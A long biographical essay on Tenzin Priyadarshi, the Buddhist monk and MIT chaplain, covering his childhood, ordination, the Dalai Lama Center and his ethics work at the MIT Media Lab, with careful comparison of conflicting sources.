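# Tenzin Priyadarshi: monk, MIT chaplain and director of ethics programmes

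## Childhood, monastic training and education

Tenzin Priyadarshi is an Indian-born Buddhist monk who has spent much of his working life at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He became its first Buddhist chaplain in 2002, founded the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values there in 2009, and directed the Ethics Initiative at the MIT Media Lab from 2015 to 2019. During his time at the Media Lab, it was one of two institutions that hosted a $27 million fund on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. Almost every biographical note about him begins with his childhood. He is the main source for that story, and more than one version of it has been published.

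### The flight to Rajgir

Priyadarshi comes from a Hindu Brahmin family in Vaishali, a district of Bihar in eastern India. *Running Toward Mystery* (Priyadarshi and Houshmand, 2020), the memoir he wrote with the Iranian-American writer Zara Houshmand, describes landowning relatives and a father who was a senior official in the Indian Revenue Service. The family moved from city to city because the service often transferred its officers to keep them from forming ties that might corrupt them.

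Priyadarshi dates his first vision to 1985, when he was six. He was walking to a cricket field with a friend when streaks of orange in the sky turned into men with shaved heads and saffron robes, with a deer and a small hut nearby. The friend saw nothing, and Priyadarshi's parents told him he had imagined it. Over the next four years other images recurred, both in dreams and while he was awake. One was a rocky peak above a plain. Another was a man with a shaved head and white eyebrows, who wore a yellow cloth over a white shirt and spoke only once, in a language the boy did not know.

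In 1989, aged ten, he was boarding at St. Vincent's High and Technical School, which the Irish Christian Brothers had founded in Asansol, an industrial city in West Bengal. He woke from a dream of the man at half past two one morning, packed a small bag, left his parents a note about a spiritual quest and walked out through an unguarded gate. Halfway to the station he realised that he had no money, so he stopped at the house of a family friend and asked for a hundred rupees, which he was given with hardly a question. The Kirkus review of *Running Toward Mystery* mistakenly puts the dormitory in Kolkata, where his family had just moved.

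"I had no particular destination in mind," he later said on a Be Here Now Network podcast. He ended up at Rajgir, a pilgrimage town in Bihar near the site of the ancient Buddhist university of Nalanda. The Buddha is said to have given many of his teachings on Vulture Peak, a hill there, which the boy recognised from his dreams. (In an early blurb for the memoir, still found in at least one library catalogue, he goes to a monastery in the Himalayas instead.) He found shelter at a Japanese temple.

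The temple belonged to Nipponzan Myohoji, a small order founded by the Japanese monk Nichidatsu Fujii (1885–1985). Fujii, the son of poor farmers, followed Nichiren, a thirteenth-century teacher who put the Lotus Sutra at the centre of Buddhism. Yoshiko Ashiwa's *Figures of Buddhist Diplomacy in Modern Asia* (2026), extracted in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, outlines Fujii's life. After his mother's death in 1930 he went to India, hoping to bring Buddhism back to its birthplace. He set up a hermitage in Calcutta, pledged to restore Rajgir and built a practice hall there. In 1933 he spent two months at Gandhi's ashram, where Gandhi took up his drumming and chanting. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki he devoted himself to peace and began building white monuments known as Peace Pagodas. At least eighty now stand around the world. His order never had more than a hundred clergy. They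 live in poverty, without spouses or parishioners, and chant to a hand drum in white and yellow robes.

Accounts of what happened at the temple door differ. According to summaries of the memoir in Kirkus Reviews and Open Magazine's *The Inner and Outer Life*, the boy saw a photograph of the man from his dreams and learned that this was Fujii, who had died four years before. A monk named Nabatame told him that he had been expected. Priyadarshi recounted the same greeting in a podcast interview, Chartable's *Tenzin Priyadarshi Part 1*, but there the monk speaks before the boy has said hello.

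In the earlier version, *From vision to Buddhism, monk finds a home at MIT*, an Associated Press feature, Kunzelman (2005) writes that Priyadarshi recognised one of the monks who greeted him as the man in his vision. That cannot be right if the man was Fujii. Priyadarshi's foundation has a copy of the article on its website, but the Associated Press text in a newspaper's own archive contains the same sentence, so the foundation did not introduce the discrepancy. Kunzelman may have confused the man in the photograph with a monk who greeted Priyadarshi, or Priyadarshi may have told the story less precisely at the time.

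The accounts also disagree about how long the journey and the search took. Kunzelman reports a 24-hour train ride and says the parents, who already knew of their son's fascination with Buddhism, found him eight days later. Tricycle's review of the memoir describes a two-day journey by rickshaw, train, bus and truck and finally on foot, to a place nearly 300 kilometres from the school, and a two-week search. Adding the journey to Kunzelman's eight days still gives well under two weeks. Trivedi (2005), in *Dialog between religions spurs MIT’s Buddhist chaplain*, an article for the newspaper India New England, mentions only an overnight train.

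None of this changes the basic story that a boy of ten ran away from school, reached Rajgir, and had to go home. But the accounts agree on this largely because they all trace back to Priyadarshi, and nobody else can confirm the dreams. The dreams may have an ordinary explanation. The man in them wore the colours of Fujii's order, which had been active in Bihar and Calcutta since the 1930s, so Priyadarshi could have seen such a monk, or a picture of Fujii, as a small child and forgotten it, though this is only a guess. He admitted to Kunzelman that the story sounds too fantastic to be true, and added, "I have no reason to fabricate it."

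### The family's terms

According to Kunzelman, the monks had taken him in without realising that he was a runaway. They could not keep him against his parents' wishes once an uncle found him. Back home, his father called together 76 members of the extended family, who questioned him for several hours about his plan to convert and become a monk. The memoir calls this "trial by family". Tricycle's reviewer describes the relatives as modern, secular Brahmins, including scholars and political leaders. One told him that full-time religion was for people with no education and no other way to survive. The relatives also asked why he should be a monk when he could earn respect and "make a difference in the world" in other ways.

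Being the only son made it harder for Priyadarshi to become a monk. He described the difficulty to Trivedi as "How could the son of a bureaucrat become a monk?" and said he could understand the pressure on his parents. When angry, his father threatened to have the Japanese monks deported.

The two sides settled on a compromise that neither much liked. He would go to school by day, attend prayers at a local Buddhist temple before dawn and at night, and be allowed to visit Rajgir in the holidays. What he saw at Mother Teresa's orphanage, near the family's home in Kolkata, made him think about charity and how some problems called for large-scale solutions and others for simple giving. Goyal, in *India has been able to manage complex conversations better than US*, describes him as "training and learning under Mother Teresa", which sounds more like an apprenticeship than Open Magazine's summary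 of the memoir does.

Priyadarshi spent a week or two at Rajgir as a boy, then lived at home while attending school. Official biographies say only that he entered a Buddhist monastery at the age of ten, which suggests that he grew up in one. This description appears in Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Alumni/Alumnae Council Announces Inaugural Gomes Honors Recipients* (2013), in a profile by the Mind & Life Institute (2014), which promotes dialogue between Buddhism and science, and in many other places.

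The phrase has some basis. The memoir has a chapter titled "Diksha: Passage into a New Life" between the arrival at Vulture Peak and the family trial. *Diksha* is Sanskrit for initiation, so the monks may well have admitted him by some rite during that first stay. Kunzelman also describes him as dividing his time afterwards between an ordinary school and the monastery. But Tricycle's reviewer remarks that Priyadarshi never joined a traditional monastic community, and he writes in the memoir, "The whole world is my cloister." It would be more accurate to say that he began training with monks at ten and took his vows some years later.

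### Nepal, Varanasi and ordination

According to Kunzelman, Priyadarshi left India in 1992 to study Buddhism in Nepal and Japan, and started college in the United States in 1996. Harvard Divinity School's *Peter J. Gomes Memorial Honors 2013* (2013) also mentions training in India, Nepal and Japan. The memoir's reviewers describe a less continuous path. In their accounts, he visited temples in India and Nepal, escaped again, this time to Nepal, and worked there beside Nabatame before taking university entrance examinations.

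Nabatame was murdered in Nepal before his pupil was ordained, and the reasons are in dispute. Open Magazine, following the memoir's tentative account, mentions a possible trail of corruption linked to UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency. A Japanese monk whose name appears as Navatame is buried beside the World Peace Pagoda at Lumbini, the Buddha's birthplace. Lonely Planet, which does not name the monk in that grave, says that anti-Buddhist extremists killed him while the pagoda was under construction. In another version, the killers were robbers from India.

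The murder made Priyadarshi reconsider what a life of religious service should look like. He admired Fujii's pacifism, but was no longer convinced that "drumming and chanting" was the most effective thing he personally could do. At some point he was also shocked to see that monks and nuns could sink to "jealousy, one-upmanship" over money, according to a passage from the memoir quoted by Thrive Global.

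He still wanted full ordination. According to Kirkus Reviews, he failed his university entrance examinations so that he could pursue it, and his family then sent him to live with an uncle in New York and go to college there. A scholarship for a year of study abroad took him back to India, where he resumed his monastic education.

That year is probably when he studied at Varanasi, the Hindu holy city on the Ganges, and at nearby Sarnath, where the Buddha gave his first sermon and where Tibetan exiles have an institute of higher studies. Publishers Weekly's *Running Toward Mystery* (2019) mentions universities in Varanasi and identifies his teacher as Samdhong Rinpoche, a Tibetan scholar and monk ("Rinpoche" is an honorific for revered teachers). Samdhong introduced him to Tibetan Buddhism and to the politics of the Tibetan diaspora, which contributed to his later interest in conflict resolution.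 This was a change of Buddhist school, since his boyhood practice had come from a Japanese order devoted to one scripture and his main teachers from then on were Tibetans.

One of them was Drubwang Rinpoche, whom Priyadarshi met at Sarnath. In a passage of the memoir reprinted by the Indian news site Firstpost, Priyadarshi and Houshmand describe how the young man went to Drubwang's hermitage near Dehradun, in the Himalayan foothills, a couple of months later and asked for instruction. Drubwang told him that he did not teach and had no room for him, but that he could stay at the monastery and meditate on impermanence. If he understood that, Drubwang said, he would understand everything. When Priyadarshi asked how to go about it, Drubwang replied that he already knew. Priyadarshi kept coming back, learned some of the practices from Drubwang's other students, and often sat in a corner for long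 stretches while little was said. Drubwang taught the general public only *om mani padme hum*, the six-syllable mantra of compassion that every Tibetan knows, and he sent people who wanted prophecies or advanced secret teachings back to it. Biographical notes list several more Tibetan Buddhist teachers, including Sakya Trizin and Kushok Bakula Rinpoche.

The Dalai Lama, the most senior figure in Tibetan Buddhism, gave Priyadarshi his monastic vows. Accounts of his life usually mention this ordination but rarely date it. Harvard Divinity School says only that it came after his time in Rajgir. Kirkus Reviews treats it as the outcome of the studies he resumed during his year abroad from college, and Kunzelman puts it before his bachelor's degree. Together, these accounts suggest he was ordained between 1996 and 2001, in his late teens or early twenties.

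In a later online profile, *Tenzin Priyadarshi*, a photographer who took his portrait at the Javanese temple of Borobudur writes that the Dalai Lama recognised him at a young age as a *tulku*, the reincarnation of an earlier Tibetan teacher. It is doubtful that this happened in his childhood. A Tibetan lama's biography would normally begin with such a recognition, but neither Kunzelman in 2005 nor Harvard Divinity School in 2013 mentions it. It also fits poorly with a boyhood in which he drummed with Japanese monks and came to Tibetan Buddhism only later. A recognition in adulthood would fit better with the rest of his biography and with the title Rinpoche, which others now give him.

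### Le Moyne and Harvard

Priyadarshi attended Le Moyne College, a Jesuit institution in Syracuse, New York. The college's *Award Honorees* (2025) lists him in the class of 2001, with philosophy, religious studies and physics as his fields, and the Mind & Life Institute adds that he graduated summa cum laude. Kunzelman writes that he "enrolled at Syracuse" to study physics, and The Hindu's *Tenzin Priyadarshi Rinpoche on Buddhism, happiness and living in moderation* also places him at "Syracuse", which readers may take to mean Syracuse University.

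After Le Moyne, he went to Harvard Divinity School, which lists him as a 2003 Master of Theological Studies graduate. Biographies usually describe the degree by its subject, comparative philosophy of religion.

Some institutional biographies overstate his education. *The Venerable Tenzin Priyadarshi*, a biography from the Elevate Prize, for which he served as a judge in 2021, credits him with a graduate education at Harvard and "degrees ranging from Philosophy to Physics to International Relations". Goyal's article on the MIT Media Lab's website also says he studied physics, philosophy and international relations at Harvard. Both are wrong about where he studied physics. *Mike ’69 and Patricia Holland Lecture*, an event notice from Le Moyne College, lists philosophy, physics and religious studies under his Le Moyne degree and only the philosophy of religion under Harvard. Fuller biographies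 list international relations, along with Japanese, as an undergraduate minor rather than a degree.

The Divinity School's 2013 announcement supports the same conclusion. It lists other alumni's degrees from elsewhere in the university, such as John Wilson's two in education alongside his MTS, but lists only the MTS for Priyadarshi. The error most likely arose when someone carelessly shortened a longer biography and moved his Le Moyne subjects into the sentence about Harvard.

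In 2013 Harvard Divinity School's alumni council chose Priyadarshi for its first Peter J. Gomes Memorial Honors, which commemorate a professor and alumnus of the school. The other living recipients were the writer Reza Aslan, the scholar of Judaism Susannah Heschel and the author Sarah Sentilles. Priyadarshi said he accepted the award as encouragement to continue work he had begun "with the support of many virtuous friends". Le Moyne College named him its Distinguished Alumnus for 2021, an award it has given since 1972 for professional excellence and service to society.

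He was still at Harvard when MIT was looking for a Buddhist chaplain. Colleagues at Harvard mentioned him to Robert Randolph, a Protestant minister and senior dean at MIT, who recruited him in 2002.

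## The MIT chaplaincy and the Dalai Lama Center

### The Buddhist chaplain

At MIT, Priyadarshi lived in a student residence, in a studio with a meditation room. Kunzelman reports that three students came to his first meditation sessions and weekly class on Buddhist philosophy. By 2005 the class had 30 to 40 students. He had also started "Dharma and Chai", an open forum on contemporary ethical issues, and was planning a course called "Practice of Contemplation". He thought MIT was "visibly the most stressed-out campus in the world" and hoped that meditation would help. He said students knew that he was not there to convert them. He rollerbladed around campus in his robes. John Essigmann, a professor of chemistry, saw him in the dining hall one evening discussing gravitational lensing with a physicist, and the next evening debating meditation and the brain with a neurophysiologist.

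Most sources, including MIT's own staff page, date his chaplaincy from 2002. *Dalai Lama to Help Launch MIT's Spiritual Center*, a March 2009 press article on the Center's website, gives 2001. The later date is more likely, because Robert Randolph, the dean who recruited him, marks the tenth anniversary of "the rebirth of the Buddhist community at MIT" in a blog entry, *A visit* (Randolph, 2012). "Rebirth" implies that there had been some Buddhist group before, though without a chaplain.

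The new community took the name Prajnopaya, which joins the Sanskrit words for wisdom and for skilful means, the Buddhist idea of fitting a teaching to the listener. According to William & Mary's *Prajnopaya Buddhist Community at MIT*, an essay by the student Anaise Gaillard, the community welcomes teachers from every Buddhist school but mainly follows the Mahayana. This broad branch includes both the Japanese and the Tibetan traditions in which Priyadarshi had trained. An institute of Buddhist studies and a humanitarian foundation share the name Prajnopaya.

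### Houses for Sri Lanka

The foundation's best-documented project followed the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. Brehm and Brown (2005), in *Buddhists help rebuild Sri Lanka*, describe how Priyadarshi brought MIT's Buddhists together with the foundation and a Sri Lankan partner, the Sri Bodhiraja Foundation. With a Taiwanese interfaith committee they raised more than $130,000 by the middle of January. On 27 February they dedicated 25 new homes, which had cost about $1,200 each, and the first went to women whose husbands had died in the disaster. Priyadarshi put the speed down to the influence that Buddhist monks have with the Sri Lankan government. (Brehm and Brown also write that the Dalai Lama founded the Prajnopaya Foundation. Other accounts credit Priyadarshi, and Gaillard's essay treats the Dalai Lama as a patron, which may be how the mistake arose.)

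Priyadarshi and Carlo Ratti, an architect at MIT, then set out to design a house that could better withstand a tsunami. A traditional Sri Lankan house has walls of concrete block, which a wave can knock flat. Ratti's team, with graduate students from Harvard, put the concrete into four thick columns and filled the gaps with wood or bamboo, so that water could pass through and leave the core standing. MIT News reported in *MIT team designs tsunami-resistant houses* that Buro Happold, an engineering firm in London, ran computer simulations in which the core and foundation withstood more than five times the force that a traditional house could. Engineers at Cambridge also took up the design to test with a scale model, according to the Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Tsunami-Safe(r) Housing*.

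The prototype was built that summer at Balapitiya, on the south-western coast. Howe (2005) reports in *Safe(r) in Sri Lanka*, a Boston Globe article, that the team had wanted to raise the houses on platforms but dropped the idea because local people worried about snakes and rubbish underneath. The article also reports that building materials had become scarce, so the house cost $3,500 instead of the projected $1,500.

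By that November, a group of religious organisations supported by Prajnopaya had completed 200 homes of the traditional design. Priyadarshi was still trying to raise money for 1,000 of the new kind, which Hurricane Katrina and the Kashmir earthquake had made harder. In a 2006 text on its website, Prajnopaya describes itself as "involved in the construction of over 1000 houses", but that looks like the target rather than the number built, since the firm figures are 200 traditional houses and one prototype.

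### How the Center began

Accounts of the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values usually start with the financial crisis. In *Bringing Ethics into Education*, an article for MIT Technology Review, London (2013) writes that Priyadarshi was stunned by how little ethics American schools and universities taught. He argued that people had become less religious and no longer learned ethics through religion, yet everyone assumed they would learn it somehow. When the crisis hit in late 2008, he organised informal workshops for students to discuss ethical responsibility at work and in private life. The workshops were popular, and after conversations with colleagues, alumni and donors, he helped to create the Center in 2009.

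Priyadarshi must have had the plan for the Center before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. *Dalai Lama visits MIT*, published by MIT News on the day of the opening, dates the idea to "more than a year ago". MacDonald (2009), in *Dalai Lama Center to Open at MIT* for Religion News Service, reports that the Center's programmes had already been running for a year. A copy of its 2022 tax filing, in 990finder's *The Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values Inc*, gives 2007 as the year of formation. But the crisis gave Priyadarshi a very good argument for the Center. He told MacDonald that most of the people running Wall Street had come from a few elite universities, and asked why nobody had addressed greed and deceit while they were being educated.

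The Dalai Lama opened the Center on 30 April 2009, at the end of ten days of public talks by scientists, ethicists and psychologists. He spoke in MIT's Kresge Auditorium on "Ethics and Enlightened Leadership", and the composer Philip Glass gave a benefit concert there later that day. According to *Dalai Lama Shares His Wisdom, Humor in Kresge Auditorium* (2009), in the student newspaper The Tech, he blamed greed for the economic crisis. When asked about model leaders, he singled out George W. Bush for his straightforwardness, with "reservations" about his policies. The same newspaper's *MIT holds ethics discourses* (2011) put the audience at over 7,000, but Kresge seats about 1,200, so MacDonald's "hundreds" is much closer.

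Six winners of the Nobel Peace Prize are the Center's founding members, and its own page about them gives their biographies:

- the Dalai Lama
- Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop
- Betty Williams and Mairead Maguire, who led the peace movement in Northern Ireland
- Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer
- Jody Williams, who campaigned against landmines

London writes that they helped develop the mission and choose the name. None of them is listed as a director in the organisation's tax filings, so they do not seem to have had any part in running it.

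### "In MIT but not of MIT"

The Center belongs to MIT's Office of Religious Life, which also houses the chaplains. When the Center opened, MIT News reported that it would get no money from MIT and would depend on individual supporters. Priyadarshi said the Center was "not an academic center per se", but that it would work with others at MIT.

MIT treats its chaplains the same way. In 2009 there were fifteen, all independent of the Institute, and their organisations were separate nonprofits. Randolph, who had become the Institute's first overall chaplain in 2007, said, "They are in MIT but they are not of MIT." He thought this was their great value, because it left them free to criticise prevailing views. His description fits the Center equally well. The "at MIT" in its name describes where its office is and whom it works with. Someone who reads in a biography that Priyadarshi founded and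 directs a centre at MIT could easily mistake it for one of the Institute's research centres, with a professor at its head. It is a charity with its legal home in Arizona, and it is neither funded nor organised like a research centre.

The Center's connection with MIT went beyond its address. In 2011 nineteen professors sat on the Center's steering committee, according to The Tech, and Randolph was on its board for several years. But MIT kept some distance from the Dalai Lama himself. After the Dalai Lama's visit in October 2012, Randolph wrote that the Institute, with its interests in China, was "wary of being too cozy" with him. MIT gave the visit so little publicity that staff were surprised to find security teams filling a large car park on the Monday morning.

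The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Dalai Lama Center For Ethics And Transformative Values* show a small organisation with a large reserve. Between 2012 and 2023 it reported about $10.6 million in income and $3.4 million in spending. More than a third of the income came in 2017, nearly all of it from donations. Spending reached $1 million in 2014, fell to $86,000 in 2021 and was $274,000 in 2023, when the Center had net assets of $7.6 million. The 2022 filing reports zero income and spending, but whoever completed it probably left the figures out, since the Center's *2022 Annual Report* describes new work in Colombia, Japan and Taiwan.

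The filings show no salary for Priyadarshi, only a few small benefits or other payments, the largest of which was $9,163 in 2014. The board once had about eleven members, including the biologist Edward O. Wilson. By 2022 it had three: Priyadarshi, its chairman Don Morrison, and Samdhong Rinpoche, who had taught Priyadarshi in India.

### What the Center does

The center's main course is Transformative Leadership, which Priyadarshi taught at MIT's Sloan School of Management with Sloan professor Deborah Ancona. It began as a three-day workshop, which forty MBA students took in 2009 and 2010, and the Yale School of Management offered the same programme. In one exercise, which Ancona described to London, the teachers ask students to name the best business leaders, and the students name people like Bill Gates and Steve Jobs. When the teachers then ask for great leaders outside business, the students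 name Gandhi and Mother Teresa. Ancona concludes that people may expect very different values from business leaders and from leaders in general. The class then discusses how to weigh professional success against personal integrity.

It is a good way to start that discussion, but weak evidence for Ancona's conclusion. Students who have just heard "take business out of it" will naturally avoid naming anyone in business, whatever they think of Gates's values.

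A 2015 brochure, *Transformative Leadership*, describes a longer version for executives in three modules of 18 hours each. Participants first identify their own values, then look for limiting assumptions about themselves and others, and finally practise negotiation and try to bring their personal and professional purposes together. They also get an app, Mitra, for tracking their values and emotions.

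The Center held round-table talks for groups of 25 to 30 students, usually in a residence hall and with two or three speakers. It called these talks the Ethics Initiative, the same name as Priyadarshi's later programme at the Media Lab. Phillip Clay, a former chancellor of MIT, spoke about fiscal responsibility, and the author Rebecca Skloot spoke about research on human tissue. In 2012 the Center hosted more than a dozen events. One, "Will Technology Save the World?", brought together engineers, anthropologists and people from the Media Lab, and another was titled "Solving Problems versus Nurturing People in Global Development".

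Manish Bhardwaj is the most visible of the Center's fellows. He met Priyadarshi while he was a graduate student in electrical engineering, when they worked together on a project to help tuberculosis patients in India. He went on to found Innovators in Health, a nonprofit that tries to improve how poor areas get medicines. "MIT requires a swim test to graduate but no formal course in ethics", he told The Tech in 2011. In 2023 he was due to teach an MIT course, "Entrepreneurship for the Idealist", on whether both the means and the ends of social enterprise are just.

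Outside the university, the Center trains schoolteachers to bring ethical questions into their ordinary lessons. It has also taught science and leadership to Tibetan students and monks. In 2014 MIT News reported that Tibetan high-school students were compiling an English–Tibetan glossary of mathematical terms for the Center because none existed. Around 2020 the Center held a conversation series called ["Designing for Empathy"] and introduced Transformative Citizenship, a course for American law enforcement agencies. The Center's *Our Programs* page says the course "will focus on empathy, emotional resilience and regulation", but does not name any police force that has taken it.

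### Countries and results

Biographies of Priyadarshi variously say that the Center's programmes run in five, eight or fourteen countries. The first two figures match published lists. A page on the leadership course, the MIT Media Lab's *Transformative Leadership*, names the United States, Mexico, Colombia, India and Canada. The Center's report for 2017 adds Uganda, Japan and Russia, which makes eight. The Center's programmes page, which seems to be later, lists nine countries. It omits India, Uganda and Russia and adds Spain, Taiwan, Singapore and Indonesia.

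No list names fourteen countries. These three lists together name twelve, and the 2017 report also mentions projects in France and a pilot planned for Brazil, so fourteen may be a running total of every country where the Center has worked. The 2022 report gives a figure of 20, but that includes partnerships and there is no list of the countries. Eight, as of 2017, is the best-supported figure.

It is much harder to find out whether the programmes work. According to the Media Lab's page, the leadership course has "longitudinal assessment protocols", which would mean following participants over time to see whether they change. Neither the 2017 nor the 2022 report contains any results from this, and no independent evaluation seems to have been published. The reports do give participation figures of 2,800 executives and 1,400 teachers by 2017, and over 70,000 people in person by 2022. There are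 also testimonials, such as one from a primary-school teacher in Massachusetts who found her day of training "amazing". Charity Navigator, which rates American nonprofits, has not given the Center a score for accountability because it has not received the public data it needs.

### Whether it is secular

When the Center opened, no other major science university in the United States had a centre named after a living religious leader. Its director was a monk, and its office was among the chaplains. Priyadarshi conceded to MacDonald that this might raise eyebrows among scientists. B. Alan Wallace, a Buddhist scholar, said more bluntly that it could look as though Buddhists were "trying to slip their agenda into MIT", which he called "a valid qualm". But Wallace was sympathetic to the Center, and MacDonald quotes no one who opposed it. There is little sign of a dispute on campus either. Two weeks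 before the opening, The Tech ran a favourable opinion piece, Hsiao's *The Dalai Lama Supports a Unique Opportunity* (2009).

In his speech at the center's opening, which MIT News covered in *Searching for roots of compassion*, the Dalai Lama said that he took secularism to mean equal respect for all religions and for people without one, not the rejection of religion. This is closer to the Indian use of the word than to the American one. He wanted ethics that did not rest on belief partly because he thought most of the world's six billion people were in effect non-believers, even if they sometimes went to a church, mosque or temple. He said that everyone has a "biological seed" of compassion, which education can make grow.

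Tinsley Galyean, a member of the steering committee, told London that secular ethics meant "a set of ethical values that transcend any religion or nonreligion". Priyadarshi said the contemplative exercises the Center taught were consistent with Buddhism, but also with other faiths and with atheism. According to its FAQ, the Center's name honours the Dalai Lama's work and is meant to promote secular ethics, and the Tibetan government in exile has no role in the Center's funding or programmes.

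These replies show that a Buddhist can teach secular ethics, but not that this Center does so. Wallace's own advice was to "watch what they actually do". The leadership course is clearly secular, since nothing in its three modules requires religious belief or mentions Buddhist doctrine. The Center's work as a whole is more mixed. The Dalai Lama's 2012 visit in support of the Center included two panels on the environment, the economy and peace, and a morning of teaching on Buddhism for the 21st century. The Buddhist teaching filled Kresge, while Randolph noticed that the panels did not fill their auditorium.

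## Ethics work at the MIT Media Lab

Priyadarshi's chaplaincy and the Center were both independent of MIT. His next post was within MIT, at the Media Lab, a research laboratory where engineers work with designers and artists. The post came about through Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

### Teaching with Joi Ito

Joi Ito, a Japanese entrepreneur and investor, became director of the Lab in 2011. His background was unusual for the job. According to MIT Media Lab's *Joi Ito*, he was an early investor in Flickr, Kickstarter and Twitter, served as chief executive of Creative Commons, and received his doctorate in 2018, seven years after his appointment.

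Ito writes in a September 2014 blog post that Omidyar, an old friend from Tufts University, had told him the year before to look up Priyadarshi. When Ito and Priyadarshi met, they decided to teach a class together. Ito considered himself a novice at meditation and thought teaching it would be the best way to learn.

Ito was also wary of gurus. In 1990, when he was running a nightclub in Tokyo, he half believed a book about magic numbers and messages from aliens. Then he met Timothy Leary, the American advocate of psychedelic drugs, who appeared in the book. Leary laughed and told him the whole thing was a joke. Ito had since tried various kinds of meditation "with a curious but skeptical stance".

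They called the class "Principles of Awareness". According to its description, the class examined whether self-awareness is a default state or something people have to cultivate, whether it improves performance and wellbeing, and whether technology helps or hinders it. Students had to keep an open lab book of the methods they tried and what they thought of them, and regularly present their findings to the class. For the final project, they evaluated awareness tools, techniques and interfaces aimed at "performance" and "wellbeing". The class also included lectures and visiting speakers, and the practice was to range "from meditation to hacking".

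Some students at the first session had never meditated, while others prayed regularly or had experience of several kinds of mindfulness. One asked Ito what he meant by the "there" he kept referring to. Ito realised he was using the word for the place people get to when they meditate. Priyadarshi quickly stepped in to say they should not focus on getting "there", because then everyone would want to, and that wasn't the point. Ito agreed and compared meditation to qigong, a Chinese practice of movement and breathing, which he said nobody can "win".

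This advice fits poorly with a final project that judged techniques partly by performance. The lab book suited the advice better because students had to try something and write down what happened, which they could do without accepting any Buddhist teaching or having a goal in mind.

### The Ethics Initiative

Priyadarshi directed the Lab's ethics programme from 2015. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics Initiative*, the programme's mission was to encourage programmes and "critical conversations around ethics, wellbeing, and human flourishing", and to bring scientists and engineers together with artists and policy makers. The statement does not mention artificial intelligence, although most of what people now remember of his time there concerns AI.

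The early courses were not about AI either. Slotnick (2016), in *Ethics*, lists the courses offered that October. Besides "Principles of Awareness", there was a course on empathy with the composer Tod Machover and his research group, Opera of the Future. "Designs on Awareness" was a joint project with Playful Systems, a group founded by the game designer Kevin Slavin. The Initiative's first partners at the Lab were therefore its musicians and game designers. "Group Eudaemonia", named after the Greek word for flourishing, was a series of activities on wellbeing and happiness.

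The public conversations covered a wider range of subjects. B. Alan Wallace, the Buddhist scholar who had raised the "valid qualm" about the Center in 2009, spoke with Priyadarshi and Ito. At another event, Priyadarshi discussed gaps in medical research with Helene Langevin, a physician, and Peter Wayne, who studies tai chi. Martha Minow, a Harvard law professor, joined Priyadarshi and Ito for a conversation with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Eric Salobir, a Catholic priest who works on technology. The MIT Media Lab also lists a session on the ethics of marketing with AI at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's annual festival in France.

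It is hard to judge from the Lab's website how much the Initiative produced, because its page there also collects articles by other researchers. These include one by Christian Grothoff and Alex Pentland on Libra, Facebook's planned currency, and one on how drivers make decisions in a collision. They reflect the interests of the Lab as a whole and should not be counted as the Initiative's own research. Priyadarshi's own identifiable contributions are mostly teaching and conversation.

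The MIT Media Lab's directory page, *Priyadarshi Shukla*, lists Tenzin Priyadarshi under that name as a past member and former "Strategic Initiatives Advisor" in the Director's Office. According to *Tenzin Priyadarshi*, a biography for an event at the Menla retreat centre, he was also a Director's Fellow, a title that Ito gave to people from outside the Lab whose work interested him.

Priyadarshi was an adviser in Ito's office who ran a programme, whereas Machover was a professor with his own research group. Priyadarshi's position is consistent with his better-known title, director of the Ethics Initiative, which other organisations used while he held it.

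### Ethics as optimization

In 2017–18, Priyadarshi was a fellow at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford University, supported by the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. The institute's profile, *Tenzin Priyadarshi*, describes his project as "a framework for establishing ethics and governance of Artificial Intelligence" but gives no details of the framework. The fellowship is the clearest sign that AI had become a main subject of his own work, rather than just one topic among the Lab's public events.

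On 30 January 2018, during the fellowship, he gave a talk titled "Ethics as Optimization: ReThinking Technology and the Near Long Term" (Priyadarshi, 2018) at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking. In its brief summary of the talk, the foundation notes that new technologies can change lives and disrupt markets, and that they may raise moral questions "both new and everlasting", but it does not define "ethics as optimization".

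An engineer optimises a design by choosing a measure of success, such as fuel efficiency, and looking for the version that scores highest on it. The design must also meet constraints, such as a minimum strength, whatever its score. Companies often treat ethics as a constraint, a list of things a product must not do, and check it shortly before launch. "Ethics as optimization" suggests making ethics part of the measure of success instead, so that designers work towards it from the start. The Ethics Initiative's mission statement similarly refers to helping people to "optimize designing for humanity".

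The final project in "Principles of Awareness" shows what difference this could make. Suppose one meditation app helps people concentrate for longer but leaves them anxious, while another helps slightly less with concentration but leaves them calmer. The first is better if performance is the only measure, but the second may be better if wellbeing also counts. The second app's designers would then have had a reason to care about anxiety before anyone complained.

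A good objection to this way of thinking is that optimisation lets a large enough gain in one thing make up for a loss in another, and many people think some moral rules do not allow such trade-offs. A company, for example, should not be able to make up for lying to its customers by selling a sufficiently useful product. A monk's vows are rules of this kind, because they forbid certain acts however much good those acts might do. The most defensible version of the idea is probably to pursue an ethical aim within a few firm rules. A designer who wants to maximise human flourishing would still need some way to tell whether it has increased.

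### The Council on Extended Intelligence

Priyadarshi joined the Council on Extended Intelligence, which the Media Lab launched in June 2018 with IEEE, the world's largest professional organisation for engineers, and its standards association. Measurement was one of the council's main concerns.

"Extended intelligence" was meant as an alternative to "artificial intelligence", which Ito thought encouraged people to see humans and machines as opponents. The Council on Extended Intelligence bases the idea on the hypothesis that intelligence forms in networks of people and machines rather than in any single "collection of neurons or code". On this view, anyone who wants to improve intelligence has to look at the whole system, including the people a technology affects. In the Council's founding statement, members agreed that developers should deal with predictable risks when they first design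 a system and "not as an afterthought", which is close to the idea of ethics as part of the design goal.

The Council planned three projects:

- an introduction to extended intelligence and participatory design, with articles, webinars and a curriculum
- a template for data policy that governments and organisations could use to give people more control over their digital identities
- a template for measuring wellbeing, as an alternative to judging progress by economic growth

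The third, "Enlightened Indicators", was to draw on existing measures such as the OECD's Better Life Index and the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. The Council argued that gross domestic product and similar figures reward short-term gains, and that AI would probably make this worse and concentrate wealth further. In 2019 it published a report, *The Case for Extended Intelligence*, as a request for comments. The report has a section on each of the three subjects.

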